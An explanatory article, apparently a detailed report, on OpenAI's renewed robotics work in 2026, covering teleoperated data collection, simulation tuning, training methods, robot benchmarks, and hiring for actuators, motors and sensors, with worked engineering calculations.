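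The new arrangement also puts the two halves of "co-design" under different executives. The first team's experience suggests this could cause problems. Changes to the hand and the simulator ruined that team's 2018 policy within a year, so the people training a model need to know quickly when somebody alters the machine. OpenAI may, however, have set up ways for engineers to cooperate across departments.

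OpenAI insists that it is not retreating from robotics, and some evidence beyond its own assurances supports this. David Schnurr, an engineer at the company, wrote on X that the robotics research was continuing and that 15 related jobs were open, according to 凤凰网. Those jobs made up under 2% of the more than 800 vacancies across OpenAI. However, OpenAI reserved booth 208 at CoRL, a leading conference on robot learning, and left it empty, though a late reorganization could explain this. Sora is a better reason for caution, because OpenAI promised in March that its video research would continue for the sake of robotics but had adopted a different approach by November.

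Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people work on its robots. The 19 openings in May and the 15 in November don't show the team's size, because an opening disappears whether OpenAI fills it or gives up looking. The only reported headcount comes from Business Insider, which found about 100 people collecting training data at OpenAI's San Francisco laboratory in January 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026). They worked in three shifts, and the figure excludes the engineers and researchers who would use the data.

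## How OpenAI collects data and trains its robots

OpenAI's first robotics team trained a robot hand in simulation, without demonstrations. Its second team also uses simulation, but has people steering robot arms around the clock to record demonstrations. OpenAI has not published the second team's training method. Most of the evidence comes from its job listings, which describe the work, and from press reports that appear to draw on a single Business Insider article of January 2026.

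### The laboratory in San Francisco

OpenAI's *Field Engineer*, a job listing for someone to keep its robots running, says the company's robotics work depends on data from "a large, live operational environment". It consists of many workcells, each a station with a robot, its sensors and a work surface. The workcells' set-ups keep changing, and OpenAI tolerates little downtime. The engineer would work through a queue of fault reports, look for failures that recur across the fleet, and help turn prototype systems into regular ones.

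The people who steer the robots work for another company. OpenAI's job posting for an *Operations Manager, Data Acquisition* mentions "a large managed workforce" and an unnamed services partner. The manager would hold this partner to output and quality targets, keep the stations stocked with materials, and expand the operation while enforcing the same standards at every site.

OpenAI's listing for an *Operations Program Manager* is much like one for a factory job. OpenAI looks for experience with Lean and Six Sigma, two methods of reducing waste and defects in manufacturing. The manager would track how much of the day each station is in use, how long a task takes, how productive the operators are and how good their data is. Time studies, in which someone times each step of a job, would show where work is delayed.

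Business Insider's figure of about 100 data collectors came from unnamed insiders. According to Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's renewed push into robotics*, the collectors were teaching a robot arm to do household tasks, in the same building as OpenAI's finance team. TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026) says the lab opened in February 2025 and more than quadrupled in size within a year. Gizmochina reports that it runs 24 hours a day and has at least a dozen robotics engineers. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI builds secret robotics lab to train household agents* (2026) says the robots are Franka arms and that a second lab is planned in Richmond, California.

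These reports agree, but they may all repeat the same article, so OpenAI's own listings are a better check. The use of a services partner supports Shopifreaks' description of the operators as contractors, although Business Insider wrote that the laboratory "employs" them. The shift managers in the *Field Engineer* listing fit a laboratory that works in shifts, and the plan for several sites fits the second laboratory in Richmond. The listings do not confirm the figure of 100 operators or the fourfold growth, and it is unclear whether the laboratory quadrupled its floor space, staff or robots. All of these numbers are nearly a year old.

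Several reports described a humanoid laboratory, but Gizmochina says the lab focused mainly on low-cost arms. That makes sense at an early stage, because a fixed arm is enough for recording how to handle objects and cannot fall over. The recordings would transfer only partly to a humanoid, whose arms may have different joints and whose body moves while it reaches.

### From one demonstration to a working policy

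According to Gizmochina, the operators use a 3D-printed controller called GELLO, which Philipp Wu and colleagues at Berkeley introduced in 2023. GELLO is a small copy of the robot's arm, with the same joints and an angle sensor in each. The operator moves the copy by hand, and the robot moves its joints to the same angles. The parts cost less than $300. Wu and colleagues built one version for Franka arms, which fits the report that OpenAI uses those arms.

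Suppose the task is to put a plate in a drying rack. The plate and all the numbers are illustrative, but OpenAI's job listings cover the preparation, recording, checking and evaluation described below.

A technician has calibrated the cameras and put a plate on the table. The operator moves the small arm, grips the plate, carries it across and lowers it between two wires of the rack, which takes 20 seconds. Thirty times a second, a computer stores the camera images, the robot's joint angles and the angles the operator commanded. This gives 600 pairs of an observation *o* and an action *a*. Each action is a list of eight numbers, one for each of the Franka arm's seven joints and one for the gripper.

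Recording both the commanded and the actual joint angles is useful because the difference between them contains some information about force. If the rack stops the plate when one joint is 2 degrees (0.035 radians) short of its target, and the controller applies 200 newton-meters per radian, the joint is applying about 7 newton-meters of torque. The operator can't feel this through a simple controller. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) gives the missing sense of touch as one reason teleoperation does not always produce good data on delicate handling.

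The recordings then go through a quality check, and designing it is one of the duties listed in OpenAI's *Robotics Software Engineer*. Some faults are hard to see. If the camera images arrive a tenth of a second late while the hand moves at 30 centimeters a second, every picture shows the hand 3 centimeters from its recorded position. A policy trained on this data would learn to reach for the wrong place. Potter understands that only a fraction of teleoperation data ends up being useful for training.

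The collection as a whole also has to be checked for variety, because a policy trained on five thousand flawless recordings of the same white plate in the same spot would learn little about other plates. OpenAI's job listing for a *Data Lead, Robotics*, which has since closed, therefore included building tools to check both the diversity and the quality of the data.

OpenAI does not mention imitation learning in any of these listings, but it is the usual reason for recording operators, and OpenAI almost certainly uses it. In its simplest form, training adjusts the policy π to reduce the error

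*L* = average of ( π(*o*) − *a* )² over all recorded moments

If the operator commanded an elbow angle of 42 degrees and the policy computes 45, the error for that joint is 3² = 9. A 6-degree gap would give an error of 36, so training puts more weight on correcting large mistakes.

OpenAI probably builds its robot policy on an existing model. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how Google researchers did this in 2023, when they took a language model that could interpret images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The result, RT-2, was the first vision-language-action (VLA) model. A VLA model takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. RT-2 could already recognize a banana from its earlier training, so the demonstrations only had to teach it how to move. OpenAI has plenty of language models that can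 interpret images, and in 2025 it was looking for a simulation engineer who wanted to challenge "large action models". But it has not described how it trains a robot policy.

A policy that closely matches the recordings may still fail to put the plate in the rack, since small mistakes can carry the arm into positions that no operator demonstrated. The policy therefore has to be tested on a robot, with plates that were not in the data. If it succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. If it succeeds in 140 of 200, the range narrows to about 63% to 76%. Hundreds of attempts are tedious if a person has to put the plate back each time, which is presumably why OpenAI wants software engineers to help develop "automation tools and machinery" for evaluation.

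The failures then determine what to record next. If five of the six failures involved glass plates, which cameras detect poorly, the operators could spend the following week recording with glass plates. OpenAI wanted its data lead to link evaluation and collection more closely.

### Making the simulator match the robot

OpenAI is still pursuing simulation. In August 2025, Interesting Engineering carried its listing for a simulation engineer to build digital twins (simulated copies) of "our in-house robots" and their tasks, controllers and sensors. "In-house" could mean robots that OpenAI designed or just robots in its laboratory. The engineer would develop software for domain randomization, which the first team had relied on, and for task randomization, which varies what the robot has to do. Task randomization addresses a weakness of the robot hand, which used policies that were each trained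 on a single task.

For the newer job of simulation realism engineer, OpenAI wants someone to define numerical measures of the simulator's realism, design experiments that find where it is wrong, tune it and track whether old errors return.

Friction gives a simple example. An engineer slides a cup across a real table at half a meter a second and measures how far it travels before stopping. In the usual textbook model, the distance is

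*d* = *v*² / 2μ*g*

where *v* is the starting speed, μ the friction coefficient and *g* the acceleration of gravity. If the simulator has μ = 0.6, the simulated cup stops after 2.1 centimeters. The real one travels 3.2. The gap of 1.1 centimeters is the measure of realism, and lowering μ to 0.4 removes it.

The engineer then has to test the new value at a different speed. At one meter a second, the tuned simulator predicts that the cup will slide 12.7 centimeters. If the real cup slides 14, friction evidently changes with speed, and the textbook model is too simple for this table. Someone has to decide whether an error of 1.3 centimeters matters for the robot's tasks. It probably does not matter for pushing a cup across a counter, but it might for fitting a plate between two wires.

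OpenAI lists contacts, friction, mass, density and solver settings among the things to tune. The solver is the part of the simulator that calculates motion in small time steps. If the steps are too long, a simulated finger can sink into a plate before the program detects the contact, and the program may then push the two apart with far too much force. A policy in training can learn to exploit such errors, which makes it perform worse on a real robot.

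Sensors and images need the same treatment, because a policy trained with a simulated camera that has no delay or blur would be poorly prepared for a real one.

OpenAI mentions validating with teleoperation and with hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which real components such as a motor and its controller run against a simulated environment. It does not explain what the teleoperation is for, but one likely use is to replay an operator's recorded commands in the simulator. If the same commands put the real plate in the rack but make the simulated plate hit a wire, the difference must come from the simulator, and comparing the two recordings shows when it began. The data laboratory would then supply test cases for the simulator as well as examples for the policy.

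Measuring physical properties narrows the ranges that training has to randomize. If careful tests put friction between 0.35 and 0.45, training doesn't need to cover everything from 0.2 to 1.0, and the policy spends less practice on unrealistic surfaces. The first team had to cover wide ranges partly because it could not model its robot hand well.

A simulator is ultimately judged by whether improving it leads to better robots, which the realism engineer would also study with researchers. This needs a separate test because a simulator can look accurate and still poorly predict how a robot will perform. In 2019, OpenAI found that two policies that did about equally well in simulation performed very differently on the real robot hand.

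### Where reinforcement learning comes in

OpenAI plans to use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, according to its job listing for a *Control Systems Software Engineer, Robotics*. The engineer would work with machine learning staff "to implement reinforcement learning models" and design the control system, from single actuators up to the policy for the whole robot.

As in Figure's Helix, the levels of such a system run at different speeds, and the engineer has to decide what each level passes to the next. If the policy outputs joint angles, the controller below it drives the motors, and the policy may still work after someone replaces a motor. Outputting torques directly allows finer control of force, but the policy then has to learn how every motor behaves.

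OpenAI does not say which level reinforcement learning would train. One likely use is balance and walking. Operators find these hard to demonstrate because they cannot feel the robot tipping, whereas thousands of virtual robots can fall over in a simulator without damaging any hardware. OpenAI also considers experience with large-scale reinforcement learning useful for the simulation engineer, which suggests that at least some of this training would happen in simulation.

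OpenAI could also use reinforcement learning to improve a policy trained on demonstrations. A policy that only imitates tends to be as slow as the operator. If the robot receives a reward for each racked plate, with a discount γ of 0.99 per step at ten steps a second, finishing in 20 seconds is worth 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13 of the full reward and finishing in 10 seconds is worth 0.37. Training would therefore push the policy to work faster. Starting from demonstrations also avoids the problem of an untrained arm never earning a reward. Robotics groups commonly use both approaches, but OpenAI has not confirmed either.

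The same engineer would run experiments to find the physical parameters of the actuators, which also matter for the simulator. If a torque of 2 newton-meters makes a real joint accelerate at 8 radians per second squared, its moment of inertia is 2/8 = 0.25 kg·m², ignoring friction. A simulator that used 0.20 would give an acceleration of 10, which is 25% too high. A policy trained in that simulator would time its commands for an arm that moves faster than the real one.

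### What 100 stations could record in a year

OpenAI has not disclosed how much data it collects, but a rough calculation shows what is possible. If 100 stations each record 8 hours a day for 250 days a year, they produce

100 × 8 × 250 = 200,000 hours

or about 23 years of nonstop robot operation. The reported workforce could in theory reach the same total with fewer robots, since 100 operators in three shifts could keep 33 stations busy day and night.

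The real figure would be lower, because robots break and some recordings are useless. If the stations record for 70% of the working day and half of the recordings pass the quality check, 70,000 hours remain. This shows why OpenAI would hire people to time tasks and track downtime. Raising the recording time from 70% to 80% would add 10,000 usable hours a year without more robots.

Even the lower number is 140 times the 500 hours that Figure reported for Helix, and about four times what Zaremba's million one-minute examples would have totaled.

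The 100 stations record far fewer hours than the robot hand practiced in simulation. The hand's Rubik's Cube policy trained on 13,000 simulated years, or about 114 million hours. The stations would need about 570 years to record that much, even if they lost no working time.

But nearly every moment of a demonstration shows the policy what a competent person did, so an hour recorded 30 times a second contains about 108,000 examples. In simulated practice, a policy trained by reinforcement learning gets only a score for what it tried, and early in training most of what it tries is useless. It therefore takes many attempts to identify which movements improved the score.

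The hand also needed most of its practice to cope with the random variation in its simulator. Real-world recordings already include the effects of friction, delays and rubber, so operators don't have to repeat a task under dozens of made-up physical conditions.

In other ways, an hour of simulation is more useful than an hour of demonstration. The policy trains on the results of its own mistakes, whereas an operator mostly demonstrates success. The simulator also gives the exact position and speed of every object, and it can repeat a rare accident a thousand times. The relative value of the two is not fixed. Demonstration is probably far more useful at the beginning, when the policy has learned nothing about the task, and simulated practice becomes more useful once the policy can do the task but not reliably.

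### How policies improve with more data

Zaremba blamed a shortage of varied robot data for the end of the first project. Later research has confirmed that variety matters more than hours of data. In work they presented in 2025, Fanqi Lin and colleagues at Tsinghua University collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran over 15,000 tests on real robots. They found that performance in new places improved roughly as a power law with the number of different environments and objects in the training data. Once they had enough demonstrations for each environment, adding more made little difference.

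A power law means that the error falls as

error = *c* × *N*^(−α)

where *N* is the number of environments and *c* and α are constants. If α were 0.5, going from 10 rooms to 40 would halve the error, and halving it again would take 160. Progress is predictable but gets steadily more expensive. Still, Lin and colleagues found that four people could gather enough data in one afternoon for about 90% success on two tasks in unfamiliar surroundings. A policy for a single simple task no longer faces much of a data shortage.

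A general household robot needs much more varied data. In 2025, Physical Intelligence trained its π0.5 model on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, and on much more data from other robot recordings and the web. The model could then tidy kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data, though not always successfully. In November 2025, the startup Generalist announced that it had 270,000 hours of real handling data and was adding 10,000 hours a week. It too reported that performance improved steadily with more data, provided the model was large enough.

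These results suggest a weakness in OpenAI's approach. A hundred stations in one building could record many hours of data on similar tables under similar lights. Operators can change the objects and backgrounds, but adding a second laboratory in Richmond does not provide the variety of a hundred different kitchens. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes an operator elsewhere in the industry who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. By Lin's measure, most of those hours would add little. The data lead's job emphasizes diversity, which suggests that OpenAI knows about the problem.

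Collecting data outside a laboratory has become easier. Matthias Plappert, who worked on OpenAI's robot hand and on the Alice and Bob project, now does research on his own. *Building a robotics research setup that lives next to my desk* (Plappert, 2026) describes an industrial-grade arm with two cameras and teleoperation for under €5,000, excluding tax and computing. The tabletop set-up he used at OpenAI around 2019 and 2020 cost roughly ten times as much, and the work took a team of about 20.

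Other companies collect training data without a robot. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes Memories.ai, a startup that pays gig workers to film themselves doing physical work and whose customers include three unnamed frontier AI labs. Such video is cheap and varied, but it lacks the robot's commands and the forces involved. The labs' purchases show that they still want more data than they have.

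OpenAI's salaries suggest the same thing. *OpenAI Offers Robotics Engineers Base Salaries Up to $500K* (Cross, 2026) found that OpenAI's best-paid robotics opening in September was for a machine learning engineer to build data infrastructure for training. Cross takes this as a sign that OpenAI's main problem is data, not the humanoid's hardware. But OpenAI normally pays machine learning engineers well, so the salary itself proves little. Stronger evidence is that OpenAI was still advertising the job after releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

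### What the latest robots can do

Google DeepMind provides the best recent evidence from real robots. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented the company's latest VLA model on 10 November. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 real tasks, such as tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that success rates rose 30% to 100% over the earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, and that the robots worked 20% to 30% faster.

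Some of the largest gains were on tasks with a lot of physical contact. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that success at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0% to 93%, and at moving a hanging cup to a table from 29% to 75%. Success at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush rose from 0% to 52%, which is a big improvement but would still frustrate the owner of a household robot.

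In a pilot on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, the humanoid Apollo 2 sorted metal brackets into containers with 96% success. One DeepMind model tracked the overall job, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. 凤凰网科技 points out that DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25, the true rate could be as low as 80%. Even at exactly 96%, a robot that handled 1,000 brackets a day would get 40 wrong. The pilot shows that a humanoid can do real factory work for a while, but sorting the same kinds of parts every day involves much less variety than working in a home.

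General-purpose models have complicated the data question because they can control robots after very little practice. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested several of them on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practiced a task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. It could keep only the notes and code it had written during practice.

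OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and none put any laundry in the washing machine.

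This result is remarkable for five practice runs per task. It would be less surprising if OpenAI included recordings from its laboratory in Astra's training, which it may have done. But Anthropic is not known to run a robot laboratory near this scale, and its model could do many of the same things. A large collection of robot recordings therefore seems unnecessary for tasks that mostly require understanding the scene and moving to the right place.

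The failures are harder to interpret. Laundry changes shape, and a dish has to fit between the prongs of a rack, so both tasks depend on controlling contact. More data on contact would probably help, and DeepMind's progress with the toolbox shows that such tasks are not out of reach for a model trained to control robots. But the language models might also do better with faster control or more practice, so the test does not prove that they failed for lack of data.

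Other comparisons have produced similar results. Playground, a company that evaluates robot policies, ranks language models first and second in its index, ahead of every dedicated robot policy. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best policy in November succeeded at least 80% of the time on 43% of the tasks in five benchmarks, up from 25% of the tasks three months earlier and 17% a year before that. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

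RoboColiseum, a simulated test of slightly older models, showed a clearer division. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, four general-purpose models beat specialized policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four trailed a specialized policy at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. One had trouble lifting a pot with two arms until the researchers told it to hold the handles. It had recognized the pot but lacked information about how to pick it up, the kind an operator's recording contains.

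Speed is the other problem. In one RoboColiseum experiment, a task averaged 32.5 minutes, or 58 minutes when the researchers stopped telling the model how far its movements had missed their targets. Williams reports that Astra pauses for seconds at a time to think. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, expects robots to need a small model on board in case the internet connection fails, Williams also reports. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks that one large model could eventually do both the reasoning and the movement.

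The shortage Zaremba described has therefore eased considerably but not ended. For simple handling, companies can now buy cheap robots, record demonstrations in an afternoon, or use a general-purpose model that needs hardly any demonstrations. They still lack varied recordings of tasks involving difficult physical contact and a way to make the best models fast enough.

Astra could help with both. Williams expects researchers to use it to create simulated environments and training data. For example, it could work slowly through a task thousands of times in simulation, and a small, fast policy could learn from its successful attempts. That would replace many hours of human labor with computing, which OpenAI has in large amounts. But Astra cannot demonstrate a task it cannot do, so for now OpenAI would still need people to show its robots how to load a washing machine.

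## Hiring engineers to build the robot's body

On 31 May 2026, three months before he committed OpenAI to a humanoid, Sam Altman used a post on X to recruit engineers for OpenAI Robotics. eWeek reported the same day that he wanted "exceptional" people in hardware, operations, systems and machine learning to help "program and manufacture robots that are useful for society." Manufacturing goes further than a research project needs to, since a laboratory can buy its robots.

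OpenAI had begun hiring before the post. OpenAI's *Actuator Design Engineer* (2026), an advertisement for someone to design the units that move a robot's joints, went up on 28 May on the job board of Khosla Ventures, an OpenAI investor. Since January 2025, the team had been looking for someone to work on gearboxes and motors.

### Counting the vacancies

Business Insider found 27 robotics jobs on OpenAI's careers page in September, up from 11 in May, according to Tătaru (2026), in *Salariu de 500.000 dolari pe an pentru un inginer*. That looks like rapid growth, but other counts from the same months don't fit a steady rise:

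| Date in 2026 | Jobs | What the count covered |
|---|---|---|
| May | 11 | Robotics jobs on the careers page (Business Insider) |
| 14 August | 23 | Careers page search for "robot" |
| Early September | 19 | Robotics positions in San Francisco (Forbes) |
| 19 September | 27 | Careers page search for "robotics" |
| November | 15 | Jobs related to robotics, according to an OpenAI engineer |

Differences in counting are a more likely explanation for these numbers than OpenAI dropping four vacancies in about three weeks and then adding eight in two. A word search finds jobs in any department, and both searches turned up a job for a commercial lawyer for the robotics business, which Forbes may have left out. The engineer who gave the figure of 15 was defending OpenAI's commitment to robotics research, so he may have counted only research-related jobs. 宋's figure of 19 openings at the time of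 Altman's call in May is probably Forbes' September count attached to the wrong month.

Even counting the advertisements the same way every week would show only the net change. A fall from 23 to 19 could mean that OpenAI removed four advertisements and added none, or that it removed twelve and added eight. OpenAI was certainly adding some, because between 21 August and 26 October its site carried at least five robotics jobs whose titles had not appeared in the 14 August search.

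Removed listings are harder to interpret, because a job may have been filled or withdrawn. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), a page from a job-alert service that archives advertisements, groups 55 removed OpenAI listings under the heading "Filled or pulled". Other listings rarely come down. In August, one for a safety researcher had been open for 3.2 years, which suggests ongoing recruitment more than a single vacancy.

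Based on the counts, OpenAI kept at least about ten robotics jobs open from May to November. It probably had more in September than in May, since Business Insider compared the same careers page in both months.

### The 22 openings of 14 August

A single day's list is more informative than the totals because it gives the titles. On 14 August OpenAI had 734 open jobs, of which 23 matched the word "robot". One was the lawyer, in the legal department. The other 22 belonged to the Robotics team, all of them in San Francisco, and they sort roughly like this:

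| Kind of work | Openings | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, electrical, actuator and firmware | 10 | Three actuator designers; engineers for mechanical design, sensing, soft goods, electronics, firmware and heat; a prototyping technician |
| Simulation, machine learning and data systems | 5 | Two engineers for distributed data systems; one each for simulation, training systems and running models on robots |
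| Data collection | 4 | A field engineer, a robotics software engineer and two program managers |
| Supply | 2 | An inventory manager and a technical commodity manager |
| Safety | 1 | A lead safety engineer |

Some of these placements are debatable. The "Lead Thermal Simulation Engineer" uses simulation, but presumably to study how a machine sheds heat, so the job belongs with the hardware. The OpenAI field engineer repairs robots, but those robots record training data. The hardware group would still be the largest if either job were moved. The two openings for distributed data systems have nearly the same title and may be a single vacancy that OpenAI would fill with either a machine learning specialist or a software engineer.

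The three actuator jobs suggest that OpenAI plans to design its own actuators. One engineer would design the complete unit, another its magnetic parts and the third its gears. A company buying finished actuators would need someone to choose them, but not a gear specialist. As humanoid.guide points out, this is more hardware development than OpenAI would need to put its model on another company's robot.

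None of the 22 jobs was for a research scientist, and no title mentioned walking or balance. These absences are weaker evidence than the jobs that were listed, because OpenAI has also advertised for a control systems engineer, which it called a "foundational role", and that job was not in the results that day.

### What an actuator engineer has to decide

An electric motor small enough to fit inside an elbow spins fast but with little force. Gears trade speed for torque, or turning force. Sensors called encoders measure the joint's angle, and the housing keeps the parts aligned and carries heat away. OpenAI wants one person to be responsible for all of this. Its *Actuator Design Engineer* listing, posted in full on the jobs site Built In, asks for at least seven years' experience and names nine properties to weigh against each other, including torque density, heat, backdrivability and cost.

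Torque density is the torque an actuator produces per kilogram of its weight. It matters more in an arm than in a machine that stands on the factory floor, because the shoulder has to lift the elbow's actuator as well as whatever the hand is holding. Backdrivability is how easily an outside push can move the joint. It is high in a door closer and low in a car jack.

Gearing sets torque and backdrivability against each other. If *N* is the gear ratio, the number of turns the motor makes for each turn of the joint, then

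joint torque = *N* × motor torque

joint speed = motor speed / *N*

Someone who pushes on the arm has to turn the motor backward through the same gears, and so works against

friction at the joint = *N* × motor friction

added inertia = *N*² × rotor inertia

where the rotor is the part of the motor that spins. The ratio enters twice in the last formula because the rotor has to spin *N* times faster than the joint, and the gears multiply the effort of speeding it up by *N* again.

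Suppose an elbow motor produces 1 newton-meter and reaches 3,000 turns a minute. Its friction is 0.02 newton-meters, its rotor has an inertia of 0.0001 kg·m², and the hand is 40 centimeters from the elbow. Leaving out the weight of the arm and the losses in the gears themselves, three possible ratios compare as follows:

| | 10:1 | 25:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque at the joint | 10 N·m | 25 N·m | 100 N·m |
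| Heaviest load the hand can hold out | 2.5 kg | 6.4 kg | 25 kg |
| Top speed of the joint, per second | 1,800° | 720° | 180° |
| Push at the hand needed to overcome friction | 0.5 N | 1.25 N | 5 N |
| Extra mass that someone pushing the hand feels | 0.06 kg | 0.4 kg | 6.3 kg |

Raising the gear ratio from 10:1 to 100:1 makes the arm ten times stronger, but it also makes the motor feel a hundred times heavier to anyone who bumps into the arm. At 100:1, the hand is as hard to push aside as if it had a bowling ball strapped to it.

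If the robot has to hold a five-kilogram pot at arm's length, 10:1 is too weak and 25:1 looks like a sensible choice. But then there is the heat. A motor's torque is proportional to its current *I*, while its windings, with resistance *R*, give off heat in proportion to the square of the current:

heat = *I*² × *R*

Holding the pot still takes about 19.6 newton-meters at the elbow. A motor that produces 0.1 newton-meters per ampere and has a resistance of 0.2 ohms would draw 7.8 amperes and give off about 12 watts of heat at a 25:1 gear ratio. At 100:1, it would draw 2 amperes and give off less than one watt. If the housing warms by three degrees Celsius per watt, the elbow with the lower ratio would settle about 37 degrees above room temperature, which is too hot to hold. Padding or cloth would make it hotter still, so the heat specialist and the soft goods designer would have to agree on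 the elbow's design.

A bigger motor would run cooler at the same ratio, but it would weigh more and cost more. Stronger magnets would also help, but the best ones contain rare earths, which still depend heavily on processing in China, according to humanoid.guide. A saving on one joint can be repeated across the robot, because a humanoid has around thirty of them. Humanoid.guide, citing McKinsey via Forbes, puts actuators at 40 to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts. In a robot with $20,000 worth of parts, that would be $8,000 to $12,000, or roughly $270 to $400 for each of thirty joints.

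Backdrivability also matters to the people training the policy. In a joint with little friction, the motor current is a fair measure of the force on the arm, so the robot can detect contact without a separate sensor. In the example, a 2.5-newton push at the hand would be detectable in the current at a gear ratio of 25:1, but friction would mask it at 100:1. Gear friction is also hard to simulate, which is another reason a policy trained in simulation can learn something wrong about how the robot's body behaves.

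Engineers can recover the lost information by adding a force sensor to the joint, at extra cost. In early August, OpenAI (2026) advertised for someone to develop "novel tactile, proprioceptive and force sensor solutions". Tactile sensors measure touch, and proprioceptive ones measure the robot's own posture and effort. After the first team's trouble with Dactyl's touch sensors, it makes sense for the second team to want to design its own sensors.

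Some evidence suggests that better models make this kind of hardware more valuable. *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (2026), from the Chinese publication 42号电波, reports that GPT-6 did very well at coarse handling but succeeded only 10% of the time at a puzzle that required precise contact and force control. It argues that once general-purpose models can understand a scene, the scarce ingredients are touch, actuators and low-level control. One puzzle is weak support for such a broad claim, but the claim is consistent with the failures with dishes and laundry in Artificial Analysis' tests.

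### Winding motors and wearing them out

By late October OpenAI was also recruiting an engineer to design the internal parts of motors. A motor's fixed part, the stator, is a stack of thin steel sheets with copper wire wound around its teeth. OpenAI's *Mechanical Design Engineer, Motor Design & Prototyping* describes a job designing stators and rotors, building the fixtures used to stack and wind them, and working out why some builds fail. The engineer would also write instructions clear enough for technicians to repeat a successful build.

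OpenAI therefore intended to make at least its prototype motors itself, which was not obvious from the August job titles. But it planned for "low-volume" production, enough for a laboratory's own robots. By comparison, ten thousand humanoids with thirty joints each would need 300,000 actuators.

Engineers also have to test whether an actuator performs as calculated, usually on a dynamometer, a test stand where a second motor resists the actuator while sensors measure torque, speed, current and temperature. OpenAI wanted two engineers to build these stands. *Electrical Engineer, Actuator test infrastructure* covers the load motors, power supply, measurements and emergency stops, and *Mechanical Engineer, Dynamometer and Actuator Testing Infrastructure* covers the frames, shafts and guards.

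Engineers can use such a stand to measure an actuator's efficiency. Suppose an actuator takes in 5 amperes at 48 volts, or 240 watts, and turns its load with 20 newton-meters of torque at 9 radians per second. Its output is 20 × 9 = 180 watts, so it is 75% efficient and the other 60 watts become heat. If the engineers had calculated an efficiency of 85%, or 36 watts of heat, then either the gears rub more than expected or the motor is at fault, and they can find out which by testing the two separately.

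Durability takes longer to test. A joint that bends once every two seconds for 16 hours a day goes through 10.5 million cycles a year. A test stand that runs day and night at two cycles a second reaches that number in about two months. To learn whether a gear lasts three years, the team has to wait half a year or test at higher loads and hope that the gear wears out in the same way. More people cannot shorten that wait, but more test stands let the team try several designs at once.

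OpenAI was probably still comparing actuators in September. It asked the mechanical engineer for fixtures that allow "rapid changeover across actuator and motor variants", and told the electrical engineer to expect "a growing dyno lab". A company with one settled design would have less need to swap variants. Comparing actuators is reasonable a year or so before a demonstration, but a company at that stage is a long way from mass production.

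### Buying parts and preparing for production

A technical commodity manager buys one class of parts, such as gears or machined metal, and has to know enough engineering to judge the suppliers. 42号电波 describes an OpenAI listing for a robotics supply chain manager who would buy precision machining, gears and electrical components, and help take the robots from research prototypes to large-scale manufacturing. The listing also includes the sentence "We're a growing hardware company," which may not refer only to robots, since OpenAI is also developing consumer devices.

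Humanoids make this job difficult. They use harmonic drives, which are compact gears with a thin toothed ring that flexes as it turns, and roller screws, which convert a motor's rotation into a strong straight push. Few companies make either precisely enough, according to humanoid.guide. If OpenAI builds 20 robots with 30 joints each, it needs 600 sets of gears, and a late delivery of one type leaves all 20 robots without left knees, for example. A commodity manager would look for a second supplier before that happened, and an inventory manager would know how many spares were in stock.

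The other sign of larger plans is the phrase "production readiness", which appears in several of the listings. Hardware companies usually do three rounds of trial builds. Engineering validation (EVT) tests whether the design works at all, design validation (DVT) whether it survives heat, drops and long use, and production validation (PVT) whether the factory can make good units at the intended speed. OpenAI's *Technical Program Manager, Actuators* would guide the actuators "from system goals through production readiness". Its *Technical Program Manager, Sensors* would do the same for cameras, microphones, radar and laser range-finders, and OpenAI asks for experience fitting these to mobile robots. The duties of its *Firmware Engineer, Robotics* include production readiness and fault handling.

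These duties are good evidence that OpenAI wants a robot it can build repeatedly, since a research group that needed three machines for its own experiments would not plan manufacturing tests for each camera. But it is hard to tell from them how far along the work is. In early June, OpenAI told applicants for *Electrical Engineer, Robotics* that "Many of the systems we build are still being defined." As late as 24 October, the actuator program manager's tasks included getting the engineers to agree on what to build.

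It is also unclear who would assemble the robot. OpenAI expects the actuator designer to work with "manufacturing and supplier partners", and for the electrical engineering role it favors candidates who have worked with contract manufacturers. This suggests that other companies would make at least some of the parts.

### What the jobs pay

OpenAI states a range of base pay for most of these jobs and offers shares on top:

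| Job | Base pay | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Actuator design engineer | $342,000–$445,000 | 28 May |
| Electrical engineer | $295,000–$380,000 | 3 June |
| Touch and force sensor engineer | $266,000–$310,000 | 5 August |
| Electrical engineer, actuator testing | $225,000–$295,000 | 21 August |
| Mechanical engineer, actuator testing | $225,000–$318,000 | 10 September |
| Program manager, sensors | $207,000–$285,000 | 10 September |
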